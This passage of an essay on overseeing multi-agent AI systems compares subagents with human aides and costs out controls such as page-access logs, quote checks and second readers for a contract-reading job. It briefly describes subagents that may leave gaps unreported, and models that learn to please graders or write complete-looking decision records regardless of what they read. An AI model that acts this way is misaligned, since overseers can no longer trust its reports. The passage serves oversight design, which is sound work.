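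The purchasing manager gains only part of the benefit. If one agent reads all 300,000 tokens of contracts, there is no subagent that could fail to tell the orchestrator that page 12 is missing. But she still gets a 400-token note from an agent that has read 750 times as much, and that agent still decides whether to mention the missing page.

### The reading each control takes

The contract job gives a rough idea of how many tokens these controls use. The figures below rest on two assumptions: the five reports quote twenty passages of 500 tokens each, and a list of the pages a subagent opened takes 200 tokens. The orchestrator reads 5,000 tokens of reports to begin with.

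| Control | Extra tokens for the orchestrator | Extra tokens for others | Would it reveal the missing page? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the quoted passages | 10,000 | 0 | Only if a quotation reaches the end of page 11 |
| Read automatic lists of the pages opened | 1,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Ask a second set of subagents | 5,000 | 300,000 | If a second reader reports it |
| Read every full trace | At least 300,000 | 0 | Yes, if the orchestrator notices the gap |
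| Rerun one batch ten times complete and ten times with a page removed | 20,000 | 1,200,000 | No, but it shows how often the model reports such gaps |
| Replace the subagents with one agent | 295,000 | 300,000 fewer | If the agent notices and reports it |

The page list is by far the cheapest, but it works only because someone thought of missing pages beforehand. It would not reveal that a contract is an old draft or that its signatory has left the company. A second reader with a different brief might notice either problem, at three hundred times the cost. It makes sense to check every job against lists of known dangers and save second readers for contracts where a mistake would be expensive. Opening the quoted passages is also cheap enough to do routinely, and Wang and Mannby's small test suggests it would stop many of the errors a weak reader passes on.

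None of these controls requires the manager to read much more. A line saying that the reader saw pages 1 to 11 and 13 to 20 of one contract takes her a few seconds to read. If the orchestrator leaves that line out of the note, all the checking below her is wasted, so the system should send it to her directly.

### How far does the comparison with human staff go?

Agents are much easier to investigate than aides. Donald Regan replaced James Baker under the same president, but that president was also in his second term, with different problems and other new staff. Wang and Mannby, by contrast, changed only the model that read the files. Investigators of Iran–Contra were lucky that the White House kept backup tapes, whereas a developer can automatically record every step of every agent in a log that the agents can't edit. The page lists in the contract job should come from such a log, not from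 the subagents' own accounts.

That advantage extends only to agents the developer controls. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which agents belong to several organizations. If a supplier's agent summarizes the contract for the purchasing manager's agent, she can't open that agent's trace or rerun it, which leaves her in roughly the position of a president dealing with a foreign government.

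Subagents' lack of a career matters because many controls on people work through fear of being caught. Roosevelt's aide became careful after the president had surprised him once or twice. A subagent that stops running after it reports never learns that anyone checked its work. As Anthropic puts it, agents have "no reputation to lose", and a developer can copy one or give it a different job. A random audit will still find errors in subagents' work, but it will not make the next subagent more careful unless someone changes its instructions or training.

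Training gives agents incentives something like an aide's. Developers reward outputs that graders approve of, and Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3 suggests that models can learn to act on their predictions of what a grader wants. Lumbroso argues that an agent that has learned what its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor, not the task. With several layers of agents, each works toward its guess at what the one above will approve, and errors in those guesses can build up. Training can also weaken controls. If developers reward decision records that look complete, a model may learn to write them regardless of what it has read, which is a reason to keep some tests out of training.

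Copying human organization doesn't reliably help either. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, it told some to form teams with set roles and others to take assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. Neither instruction made much difference, and all the games were bad. The models differed in how they worked together. Agents on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared code and still got most of their changes accepted. Structure may matter more on other tasks, but here a chain of command didn't make up for the models' limitations.

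The largest difference may be scale. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene. If a company hands out 200 jobs a day and each job goes to five subagents, it will receive 1,000 reports a day, which would take one person 50 hours to read at three minutes each. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for limited capacity sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue, which accepted 117 of them. Each agent was only trying to get its own job done.

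Mistakes also add up differently when many subagents run on one model. In a White House with 500 staff, people have different habits, so one aide may report bad news that another leaves out. A thousand copies of one model may all leave out the same thing. But a shared habit is also easier to find. A developer who tests one copy on contracts with missing pages learns roughly how the other 999 will handle them, whereas testing one aide reveals little about the others.
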